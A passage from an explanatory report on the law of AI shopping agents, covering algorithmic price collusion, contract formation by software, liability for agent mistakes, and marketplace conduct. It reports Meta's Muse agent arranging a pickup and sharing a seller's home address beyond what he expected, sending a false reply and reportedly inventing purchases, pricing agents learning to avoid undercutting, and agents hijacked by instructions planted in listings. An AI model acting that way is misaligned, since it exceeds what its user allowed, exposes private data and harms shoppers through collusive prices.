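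The case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, went further because the landlords allegedly coordinated through a shared supplier. The government accused landlords of giving RealPage confidential data that it used to align their rents. Rico (2025) reported a settlement in November 2025 under which landlords could no longer use the software to track one another with such data. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, but it must accept a court-appointed monitor. The terms last seven years, or four if the government decides supervision is no longer needed.

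A judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement left lawsuits by several states and a class action in Tennessee unresolved, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. The federal case never reached trial, so it did not establish whether RealPage's software broke the law. The settlement targets nonpublic data, whereas an Amazon repricer can read its rivals' prices on the product page.

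California's AB 325, approved in October 2025, covers tools that use public prices. *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. A repricing service used by fifty merchants could fit that definition. But the law forbids using such a tool only when the use is part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another person into adopting the price it recommends. A marketplace that calculated prices from rivals' data and hid sellers who ignored those prices might face a coercion claim.

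AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out independent action. Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that legislators dropped an earlier ban on algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the law does not cover a company's own private pricing tool. The Sling objects that rules on shared algorithms don't address the problem on Amazon, where sellers can end up with high prices even if they use different repricers and share no secrets.

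European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but it lets a firm adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In the Eturas case of 2016, a Lithuanian travel booking system capped online discounts at 3 per cent and announced the cap to travel agencies in a system message. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. British law has much the same structure. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod, a poster seller, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site and using repricing software to carry out the agreement.

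| What the sellers did | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on prices, then programmed software to keep to them | Criminal offence | Unlawful agreement |
| Gave private data to a shared tool that recommends prices | The government sued RealPage, then settled | Probably unlawful |
| Used the same tool with public prices only | Lawful without an agreement; California also bans coercion | Depends on what the sellers knew |
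| Let separate agents learn that price cuts don't pay | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |

The last row covers most of the experiments in which agents could see only prices. A merchant who tells an agent to maximise long-run profit has not contacted a rival, and may not know that the agent avoids undercutting. Investigators would find no messages or meetings between merchants, and no shared supplier if the merchants had chosen different software.

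### Whether high prices alone should be unlawful

Some researchers want the law to cover these cases, because shoppers lose the same amount of money whether or not sellers agreed to raise prices. MacKay and the law professor Samuel Weinstein propose rules on when and how firms set prices. Hartline and colleagues would make it illegal to fail their audit. They argue that this would not damage the market, because a seller could adapt any good pricing algorithm to keep the necessary records and pass the audit.

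The main objection is that nobody knows the right price. A kettle may sell for $50 because of collusion, or because the shop paid $35 for it. Brookings warns that giving an agency broad power over prices could do more harm than good. Banning the software avoids that problem but is too blunt. San Francisco has banned automated rent-setting, and Hartline and colleagues object that such a ban also removes algorithms that promote competition. Merchants also need to know in advance what is legal, and few could predict what price their agent and a stranger's will settle on.

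A rule about conduct is easier to obey than a rule about price, because a merchant can comply with a limit on price changes without knowing what its rivals' kettles cost. The audit comes closer to judging the outcome, but it is too weak a basis for fines or prison as long as a seller can defeat it with a false $35 cost. A marketplace can reasonably act on less evidence than a court, because a seller that wrongly loses the featured offer for a week can get it back by sending in its invoices.

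## Who is bound and who pays when an agent errs

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. A stranger came to Robb's building to collect it that night while Robb was out.

Robb says Muse accepted a low price, gave out his address and arranged the pickup without his knowledge. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he had tried the agent "like a guinea pig". But he had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location and asked it to handle inquiries. When Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He says he expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

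The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported that the buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot Robb posted, in which Muse told him that the buyer arrived at about 9.15 p.m., got the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9.27, left at 9.38 and gave him a negative rating. Those times come from Muse's own summary, which is weaker evidence than the messages. Its summaries may not always be reliable, since Meta staff have reported other mishaps, including invented purchases, according to a Reuters report relayed in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). Meta calls those incidents isolated.

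Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots did not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later went through the activity with Meta and said he learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing his address. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company had found "no breach of privacy controls". Both men can be right, because the setting allowed more than Robb had understood. Robb said Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

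### How software forms a contract

Contract law traditionally requires two legal persons who have the capacity to contract and who actually reach an agreement. *Spirits in the Material World* lists these requirements as obstacles to contracting through software. Legislatures have mostly removed the obstacles by treating the software as a tool of the person who uses it.

In the United States, every state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14 of the act, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). A program and a person can also form a contract. The necessary intention comes from a person's decision to set up and use the program. The drafters foresaw that software might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition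 of an electronic agent if that happened.

Robb's sale probably falls under similar rules in Ontario. The province's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* allows valid contracts when one or both sides are automated. Its definition of an electronic agent covers a program that responds without a person reviewing the response at the time, which describes Muse's replies well. If the messages settled the item and the price, Robb may have owed the buyer a keyboard.

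The buyer's claim would be small. If Muse agreed to a price of $60 and a similar keyboard cost $90 elsewhere, the buyer could claim about $30, and perhaps the cost of the trip. Contract law would help Robb much less, since his main complaint is that a stranger got his address.

### When a mistake undoes the deal

Section 10 of the American act protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software. Suppose a shopper orders ten kettles instead of one, and the shop's automated checkout offers no chance to correct the number. The shopper can escape the contract by promptly reporting the error, following the shop's reasonable instructions for returning the kettles, and not using or benefiting from them. The rule does not apply if a confirmation screen shows the order before the shopper commits to it.

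The protection does not cover errors by the shopper's own agent. If the agent mistakenly orders ten kettles, the shopper must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That law rarely releases someone from a one-sided error unless the other party had reason to know about it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop might suspect a mistake if a household ordered ten identical kettles, but would not if it ordered one expensive kettle.

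Ontario also has a rule for important mistakes that an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent. It could have helped the buyer if he had mistakenly offered Muse $600 instead of $60 and had no chance to correct it. The rule does not help Robb, because Muse was acting for him.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law that countries can enact, deals more directly with software that behaves unpredictably. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's action to a person. Without one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under an exception in Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other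 party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

Robb's buyer had no reason to suspect anything, since people on Facebook Marketplace often accept low offers and then give an address. So the exception probably would not have released Robb. It would be more useful against a seller who tricked an agent into paying $5,000 for a $50 kettle.

Companies can fill in the details of Article 7 by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for doing this in deals between businesses. The European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

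### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

When a person (the principal) buys something through a human agent, the law creates duties on both sides. The agent agrees to act for the principal, under the principal's control, and must put the principal's interests first. An agent who breaks these duties can lose money in court. Software cannot agree to anything or pay damages, so *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cautions against treating it as equivalent to a human agent. The paper argues that agency law is still a useful guide to which disputes will arise.

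Under agency law, who is bound depends mainly on how much authority the agent had. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions and includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary to carry them out. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal allows an agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery. If the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50, but an outsider who relied on apparent authority can still hold the principal to the whole deal.

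Robb's instruction to handle inquiries leaves it unclear whether Muse had actual authority to arrange a pickup. A human assistant with the pickup address and permission to answer buyers might well have arranged a time, but would probably have checked that Robb was home. Apparent authority is clearer, because every message came from Robb's own account. Robb could have sought compensation from a human assistant who caused the same trouble, but for Muse's error he would have to pursue Meta.

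The duty of loyalty is harder to transfer to software. Suppose a shopper wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at both $425 and $450. If the agent picks the $450 offer because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller, the purchase is within budget and the shopper may never learn about the $25 loss. A human agent who did this would breach that duty. Riedl and Desai argue that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent, but training does not give the shopper a legal claim.

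Some scholars have considered making software a legal person. This could leave the other party to a deal worse off, because the owner could say that the software had made the deal, and the software would have no money. Treating the agent as a tool avoids this problem. The appeal court in Perplexity's case took a similar approach when it held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

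### What Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake came in 2024 from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for travellers after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

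The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt could reasonably rely on the answer without checking it against another page of the same website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

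A merchant whose agent tells a shopper that a plastic kettle is steel should expect the same result as Air Canada. But Riedl and Desai slightly overstate the ruling when they say the chatbot authorised a lower fare. The tribunal awarded damages for a careless false statement (negligent misrepresentation). It did not decide whether software could bind Air Canada to a new price, or whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost. Its decisions do not bind other courts, though they can be persuasive.

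Robb's buyer could use the same argument about the message "Yep I'm here!", which was false and kept him waiting. A court might expect less care from a man selling a keyboard than from an airline, especially since he did not know the message had been sent.

### Following a mistaken $500 purchase

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a coffee machine for at most $300, and the agent buys one for $500. The machine works and matches its listing. Riedl and Desai mention a real mistake in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

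**The shopper** is probably bound, because the shop received an ordinary order and had no reason to know about the $300 limit. The easiest remedy is to return the machine. In the European Union and Britain, consumers can cancel most online purchases from businesses within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If return postage is $25, the shopper loses that instead of $500. American shoppers depend mainly on the shop's policy, and private sellers often refuse returns.

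Some shops have written rules that put the risk of an agent's mistakes on the shopper. Target treats an agent's actions for a customer as the customer's own, according to the technology site SlashGear. Target also says that shoppers who buy through Google's Gemini can still return or exchange their purchases, which matters more to someone with an unwanted item than the wording about responsibility does.

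**The card issuer** must refund most unauthorised payments. American law caps a credit-card holder's liability at $50, but only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the cap did not apply, because the cardholder had let him use the card. A shopper who gives an agent a card and a $300 limit is in a similar position, so the cap might not apply if the agent overspends.

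Debit cards follow separate rules with a similar weakness. If a shopper gives another person access to an account, the bank can treat that person's payments as authorised until the shopper tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The rules refer to a "person", so a bank might instead argue that the agent is a tool and the shopper made the payment, but the shopper bears the loss either way.

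It is unclear under payment law whether a shopper has authorised a purchase made by a hijacked agent. A thief who steals a card number clearly has no authority to use it. But when a swindler hijacks an agent by planting an instruction in a listing, the agent itself makes the payment, and it does have authority to buy things.

**The seller** can lose the money later through a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. Riedl and Desai suggest that a bank can often undo a purchase this way if the shopper believes the agent exceeded its authority. That is probably optimistic for this machine, because American billing rules cover goods that never arrive or differ from what the buyer agreed to, and the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. If the bank sides with the shopper anyway, the shop may lose both the $500 and the machine.

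**The agent's provider** may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms. When Meta took over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Those terms do not govern Muse, but they show how a provider may try to shift responsibility to users.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a test that does not depend on such clauses. A user would be responsible for a commitment if they controlled or knowingly approved how the agent made it. A developer could be liable if it let the agent make costly commitments without spending caps, limits on its authority or a confirmation step suited to the risk. In the paper's example, a user's general request to arrange speaking opportunities at Davos does not authorise the agent to promise a five-figure sponsorship.

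The coffee-machine shopper has a stronger case than the Davos user because the shopper stated a limit that software could easily have enforced. A court might still reject the claim, because American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The shopper may therefore need to rely on a promise in the provider's contract or on a consumer protection law.

**The marketplace** is usually not a party to the sale. Large sites such as Amazon and eBay refund buyers for many goods that don't arrive or don't match the listing, but this machine arrived as described. On Facebook Marketplace, a buyer who pays cash at someone's door cannot expect a refund from Meta.

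| Who might bear the loss | When | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | The shop accepts a return | $25 postage |
| Shopper | No return or refund is available | $500, minus what the machine is worth to the shopper |
| Card issuer | The payment was unauthorised and the issuer can't recover it from the seller | At least $450 |
| Seller | A chargeback succeeds and the machine does not come back | The $500 payment and the machine |
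| Agent's provider | Its contract or a court makes it compensate the shopper | Up to $500 |
| Marketplace | Its buyer guarantee covers the problem | Nothing in this case |

### What mandates and logs can prove

A signed mandate could settle the coffee-machine dispute, and it could protect either the shopper or the seller. If the shopper signed an open mandate with a $300 maximum, the agent exceeded it. If the shopper approved a closed mandate for that machine at $500, they will find it hard to blame the agent.

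A digital wallet that releases $500 despite a $300 limit has failed to make a simple check, so it is more natural for the shopper to claim against the wallet's operator than against the shop, which may never have seen the limit. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that card networks have also begun to write rules for agents' purchases.

Mandates do not record everything that matters. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a test in which an agent looked for a three-night resort stay within a fixed budget. The resort's page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so the agent could not tell whether the stay was within budget. If an agent books such a room and the bill exceeds the budget, the agent may have the only record of what the page showed, because the resort may have changed it since. Shops could reduce such disputes by signing the full terms they display,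 including the total price.

*Acting with AI* relies on a complete log of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, its use of other software and its intermediate reasoning. For Robb, the most useful entry would be the exact wording beside "Allow Always". The provider holds most of these records, so a user in a dispute needs a right to see them. The records may contain private messages, so keeping a complete log creates a new risk of the kind Robb complained about.

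### When a marketplace answers for goods sold by others

An agent can choose sensibly and still buy something dangerous. A product's maker is usually responsible if a defect injures someone, but a maker or seller abroad can be hard to sue. Injured buyers have therefore tried to hold Amazon liable, with different results in different states.

California appeals courts ruled against Amazon in two cases about defective products. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery from an independent seller exploded and badly burned the buyer. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in an Amazon box, and the court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, which means without proof of carelessness. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a hoverboard caused a fire. The seller had shipped it directly to the buyer, but the court still allowed the claim because Amazon had handled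 the order and payment and controlled communication between buyer and seller.

Courts in Ohio and Texas disagreed. In 2020 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not the supplier of caffeine powder that killed a teenager. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court considered the case of a toddler who had swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, as it had the battery in *Bolger*, but the court held that Amazon was not a seller under Texas law because it had never owned the remote. The outcome in these cases depends more on how each state defines a seller than on what Amazon could have done to prevent the injury.

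The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission used federal law to avoid that disagreement. In July 2024 it decided that Amazon was a distributor of more than 400,000 items it had stored and shipped for other sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and flammable children's sleepwear. In January 2025 it ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued two months later to overturn it. The order concerns recalls, so it would not by itself compensate an injured person. Recalls are also less effective if an agent buys with a contact address that its owner never checks.

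Different rules again apply to counterfeits. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over fake Tiffany goods on its site and lost. Riedl and Desai attribute eBay's win partly to its efforts against counterfeits, part of a trust and safety programme that cost almost $20 million a year. When courts consider such efforts, marketplaces have a reason to police their sellers that a rule based on who owned the product doesn't give them.

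The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It sets out a sequence of companies that an injured person can claim against. The maker comes first. If the maker is outside the Union, the importer or the maker's authorised representative can be liable, and if there is neither, so can the company that stored and shipped the product. An online marketplace can be liable if two conditions are met:

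- it presented the product in a way that would make an average consumer think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying it; and
- it fails to identify a responsible company in the Union, or whoever supplied the product, within a month of the injured person's request.

Agents could make the first condition hard to apply. A shopper who reads only the agent's message, "I've ordered your battery from Amazon", never sees the seller's name on the marketplace's page. A court would have to decide whether to judge the marketplace by its own page or by the agent's summary, which the marketplace did not write.

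The directive also treats software as a product, so an agent's provider can be liable for a defect. But it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, not purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. A shopper whose agent overspent by $200 would get no compensation under it, and neither would someone in Robb's position.

### Who should bear the loss

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains the legal scholar Noam Kolt's proposal to divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Both questions matter, since even a careful rule does little for a victim if the person it makes liable can't pay.

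Making the principal liable is simple and protects people who deal with the agent. The buyer who dealt with Robb's account could not see its settings, and sellers would avoid agents if shoppers could disown every purchase they regretted. The principal also chooses the agent and writes its instructions. But a principal often cannot predict what the agent will do. Kolt sees a further problem with harms outside contracts. Liability there depends on how much control the principal exercised, so a user could reduce it by supervising the agent less.

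Providers can usually prevent mistakes more cheaply than shoppers can. Suppose an agent makes 10 million purchases a year, and one in 1,000 goes wrong at a cost of $100, for a total loss of $1 million. If shoppers spent a minute checking each purchase, and valued that minute at 25 cents, checking would cost them $2.5 million. A $200,000 software improvement that halved the errors would save shoppers $500,000. But if shoppers bear every loss, the provider gains little from making it, apart from a better reputation.

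Meta could have built such a check into Sentinel, a separate program that screens Muse's actions. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, PPC Land reports. Meta could have set Sentinel to require the user's approval before Muse sent a home address or agreed to a time for a visit. That change would have protected every seller who used Muse, whereas Robb could have protected only himself, and only if he had understood the prompt.

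More approval prompts are not always better, though. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93 per cent of its permission requests, a figure that the consumer technology site Techlicious cites as a sign of "approval fatigue". A provider should not escape liability just because a tired user pressed "allow". A spending cap enforced by the software does not depend on the user's attention.

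If the provider had to pay for every disappointing purchase, shoppers would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some would invent mistakes to get refunds. Small developers might also leave the market, because one expensive error could ruin them. Large providers such as Meta could absorb the cost or pass it on in fees.

A marketplace is in a good position to prevent harm from its sellers. It can remove a dangerous battery from every page, hold the seller's payout and contact everyone who bought one. It can also usually afford to compensate an injured buyer, and can recover some of the cost from sellers' deposits. But it can do little to stop an agent from exceeding a $300 limit that the marketplace never saw. Making it pay for that mistake would give it a good reason to block outside agents.

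Splitting the loss can give both shoppers and the provider some reason to be careful. In the example with 10,000 mistakes, shoppers could bear the first $25 of each $100 loss and the provider the remaining $75. The provider would pay $750,000 a year without the software improvement and $375,000 with it, so spending the $200,000 would still save it money. Bearing the first $25 would also give shoppers less reason to invent a mistake, though some might still try.

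Insurance would let a small developer offer the same protection. The expected loss is ten cents a purchase before administrative costs, and five cents after the improvement. If an insurer charges every developer the same premium, careful developers subsidize careless ones, so the insurer needs each developer's record of errors to set a fair price. Insurers would also worry about one faulty update causing thousands of losses on the same day, because the ten-cent average doesn't show how much money they would need to cover them.

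*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes requiring agents to be registered before they engage in any material economic activity. A register could help victims find the responsible company and make it harder for that company to deny responsibility. Requiring registration for every small sale would be excessive, but it would be reasonable to require a provider whose agents make millions of purchases to register and show that it can pay claims.

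For most mistaken purchases, it is fairest to let the outsider hold the principal to the deal, and then let the principal recover the loss from the provider if a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. Robb would be liable to the buyer for the wasted evening, and Meta would be liable to Robb for a prompt that did not make clear he was giving out his address. Few people would sue over either, so a provider would need to handle complaints quickly and pay small claims without a court case.

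## Where marketplaces fall short as regulators

A marketplace operator can remove a dangerous battery from every page within minutes, which no court can do. But the operator also sells advertising, takes a commission on each sale and often runs its own AI agent. A rule that protects shoppers may therefore also protect the operator's income, and outsiders can rarely tell which was the main purpose.

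### Amazon's agent on other companies' sites

While Amazon was trying to keep Perplexity's and Meta's agents out of its store, it was testing an agent that buys from other shops. Amazon's Shop Direct feature lets some American customers browse products from other retailers' websites, according to Bizcommunity. Some of these listings have a "Buy for Me" button, which tells an agent to order the product from the retailer with the payment and delivery details Amazon already holds (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers*, 2026). The listings appear beside ordinary search results, and Modern Retail (2026) notes that Amazon clearly labels them as coming from other brands.

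Sarah Burzio sells stationery, but not on Amazon. She discovered the feature around Christmas 2025, when she received orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She didn't worry at first, because they were sales. Then customers started complaining, and Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) traced the complaints to errors in listings that Amazon's AI tool had generated.

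Amanda Stewart, who founded a children's clothing brand, was also surprised to find 4,000 of her products on Amazon. She had already filled some Amazon orders without knowing where they came from. Another brand owner, Angie Chua, told Modern Retail that Amazon had made merchants into "drop shippers for them, against our will", meaning they were shipping goods to another company's customers. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, according to The Decoder. The responses show that the problem was not isolated, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of listed merchants objected, because merchants with a grievance are the most likely to answer such a survey.

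Amazon says that both features are still tests, that they bring brands more attention, and that merchants can leave by sending an email, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers*. Amazon also says it checks prices and stock. In March 2026 it began accepting product data from companies that merchants use to manage their catalogues, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. That should reduce errors, but it doesn't settle the question of consent, because merchants can't leave a programme they don't know about. Leaving also appears to be all or nothing. EcommerceBytes found that merchants could not keep the Shop Direct links to their own sites while refusing purchases by Amazon's agent.

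IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* points out that Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents while taking data from merchants' websites. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* (James, 2026) reports that Amazon complained in September 2026 that Meta had given it no advance notice of Muse's visits. Burzio, a small stationery shop, could have made the same complaint about Amazon. Amazon says it quickly removes merchants who ask, but Burzio, unlike Amazon, has no engineers to block an unwanted agent.

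Amazon defends its control over outside agents by citing security, accuracy and service. These concerns are real, and the complaints from Burzio's customers show how an inaccurate agent can harm a shop. One way to tell a genuine safeguard from a pretext is to apply it to everyone. Amazon could require every agent to identify itself, confirm the price just before paying and help with refunds. If Amazon still refused outside agents that met these requirements, or exempted its own agent from them on other sites, concern for customers would not explain the unequal treatment.

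Self-preferencing is competition lawyers' term for a platform favouring its own products or services over those of companies that depend on it. eBay faces this temptation with AI agents. It promoted its own AI shopping assistant for the 2025 holidays while updating its policy on outside agents (Value Added Resource, *eBay Encourages Buyers & Sellers To Use AI For The Holidays*). An eBay executive told Fortune (2025) that the company's advantage in building such an agent was its 30 years of data, and eBay decides how much of its current data a rival's agent may read.

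### The advertising that agents skip

Outside agents can cost an operator money even when they behave perfectly. If an operator earns $6.30 in commission and $6 in advertising on a $42 kettle, an agent that ignores advertisements cuts that income almost in half. If such agents made a tenth of all purchases, the operator's income from kettles would fall by about 5 per cent. The seller would save the $6 and could pass some of it on to shoppers, so both may benefit from a purchase that earns the operator less. The operator's own agent can keep showing sponsored products.

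Merchants may not be able to trust the operator to price those advertisements fairly. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) and 22 states sued Amazon over what they call a secret surcharge, accusing it of manipulating how it set advertising prices and overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). In November it emerged that the FTC also claims Amazon raised some prices by as much as 250 per cent, increasing its worldwide revenue by $87 million (Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*). These are allegations, and they do not concern AI agents. But Amazon runs the auction and bidders can't see one another's bids, so a merchant who paid too much would have had little chance of noticing.

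### Why high prices can suit the operator

A marketplace has the data to detect collusive pricing, but it may earn more by not intervening. Suppose collusion raises the price of an item from $10 to $12 and sales fall from 100 to 90. Revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080, and the marketplace's 15 per cent commission rises from $150 to $162. The 90 remaining buyers pay $180 more in total, and ten people no longer buy the item.

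The operator's commission rises as long as at least 84 of the 100 sales still happen after the increase. The table also shows the seller's profit, assuming the item costs the seller $6.

| Price | Sales | Revenue | Operator's commission | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $150 | $250 |
| $12 | 90 | $1,080 | $162 | $378 |
| $12 | 80 | $960 | $144 | $336 |
| $12 | 50 | $600 | $90 | $210 |

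At 80 sales the seller still gains from the higher price but the operator loses $6, so the operator has a reason to step in. Income that depends on the number of orders also weakens the operator's interest in high prices. If it made a further $1 profit on delivering each item, the ten sales lost in the second row would cut its $12 gain to $2. Shoppers who find a site expensive may also stop using it. Operators therefore do not always benefit from high prices, but they have the least reason to fight them when shoppers have few other places to go.

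### Project Nessie

Amazon also sells goods itself, and the FTC accuses it of using an algorithm to get other shops to raise their prices. According to the complaint, Amazon began testing the algorithm, called Project Nessie, in 2010 to learn which products' prices other online shops would match (Insurance Journal, 2023). It then allegedly raised its own prices on those products. If the other shops followed, Amazon kept the higher price (Fortune, 2023). In the same way, a kettle shop can raise its price to $50 once it knows that a rival's software will match it.

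The FTC says Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit. According to Fortune (2023), Amazon allegedly used it in 2018 to price items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times. GeekWire reported that the complaint also says Amazon switched Nessie off when outside scrutiny increased and back on when it thought nobody was watching.

Amazon denies this account. Its spokesperson Tim Doyle said the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old tool that was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels. He said Amazon ran it for a few years on some products, found that it didn't work as intended and scrapped it. The FTC says Amazon described the algorithm as "currently paused" and considered experiments in 2020 and 2021 to improve it. Both sides could be describing the same action, since software designed to end a price war and software designed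 to exploit rivals' price matching would both raise a price and check whether rivals follow. Evidence of how high prices rose relative to costs would help show which explanation is right.

### The state of the FTC's case

Nessie is one part of a lawsuit the FTC filed in September 2023. The larger part concerns Amazon's rules for sellers. The FTC says that until 2019 Amazon's contracts forbade sellers to offer lower prices elsewhere (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has removed offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site.

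Suppose a merchant sells a kettle for $42 on Amazon and $38 on its own website, where it pays no commission. If Amazon's pricing rule makes it lose the featured offer, it can lower the Amazon price or raise the one on its website. If it charges $42 on both sites, Amazon's rule has raised the price for people who buy from the merchant's website. The FTC and the states suing with it put the total cost to American shoppers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon answers that its pricing rules protect customers' trust. Shoppers may well resent finding a featured product cheaper elsewhere, but Amazon could also protect them by telling them about the lower price.

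In September 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the federal claims to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). Amazon stressed that a court must assume at that stage that the allegations are true. In March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims over the price-raising project, Law360 reported. Chun is due to hear the case without a jury in Seattle on 29 March 2027. In October 2026 Amazon and the FTC argued over whether to keep that date (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). They filed their last main answers on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December.

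Courts have ruled both for and against Amazon in related cases. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block alleged price-fixing by Amazon because the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing (Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*). In October a federal judge let some shoppers sue as a group over claims that Amazon's policies had raised prices on Walmart's and eBay's sites (Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*).

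### What operators can't see and don't explain

Even an operator with no conflict of interest sees only its own site. A swindler banned from eBay can open a shop on Depop with the same pictures, and a seller's agent can respond to a price cut on Amazon by changing a price on Walmart. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. They warn that agents working across organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

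Operators could pool their records, but sharing is risky. A common list of banned accounts would help sites keep out swindlers, though one site's mistake could then shut an honest merchant out of all of them. Sharing current prices could help sellers' software collude.

Outsiders see little of what a marketplace operator does. Amazon's merchants risk losing access for breaking the Agent Policy, yet Amazon has not stated how automated a tool must be before the policy covers it. Operators need to hide their detection methods from abusers, but that does not justify a vague definition of "agent", which leaves honest merchants unsure which tools they may use. According to Morton's *eBay Expands Automated Monitoring, AI Training Disclosures In Global Privacy Policy Update* (2026), eBay expanded its disclosures about automated monitoring and enforcement in its latest privacy policy. A general notice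 is useful, but a suspended seller also needs to know which listing or action caused the suspension.

Even a federal agency can struggle to obtain a marketplace operator's records. In February 2026 the FTC accused Amazon executives, including founder Jeff Bezos, of using self-deleting messages to hide evidence. Amazon called the filings "inflammatory" and asked for a special master to deal with them, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*.

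### eBay's return assistant

In autumn 2026 eBay began replacing its return form with an AI assistant that asks questions in a chat. The buyer's stated reason for the return affects which policy applies. If an item doesn't match its description, eBay's Money Back Guarantee covers it even when the seller accepts no returns. If the buyer has changed their mind, the seller's policy applies, and the seller may refuse the return.

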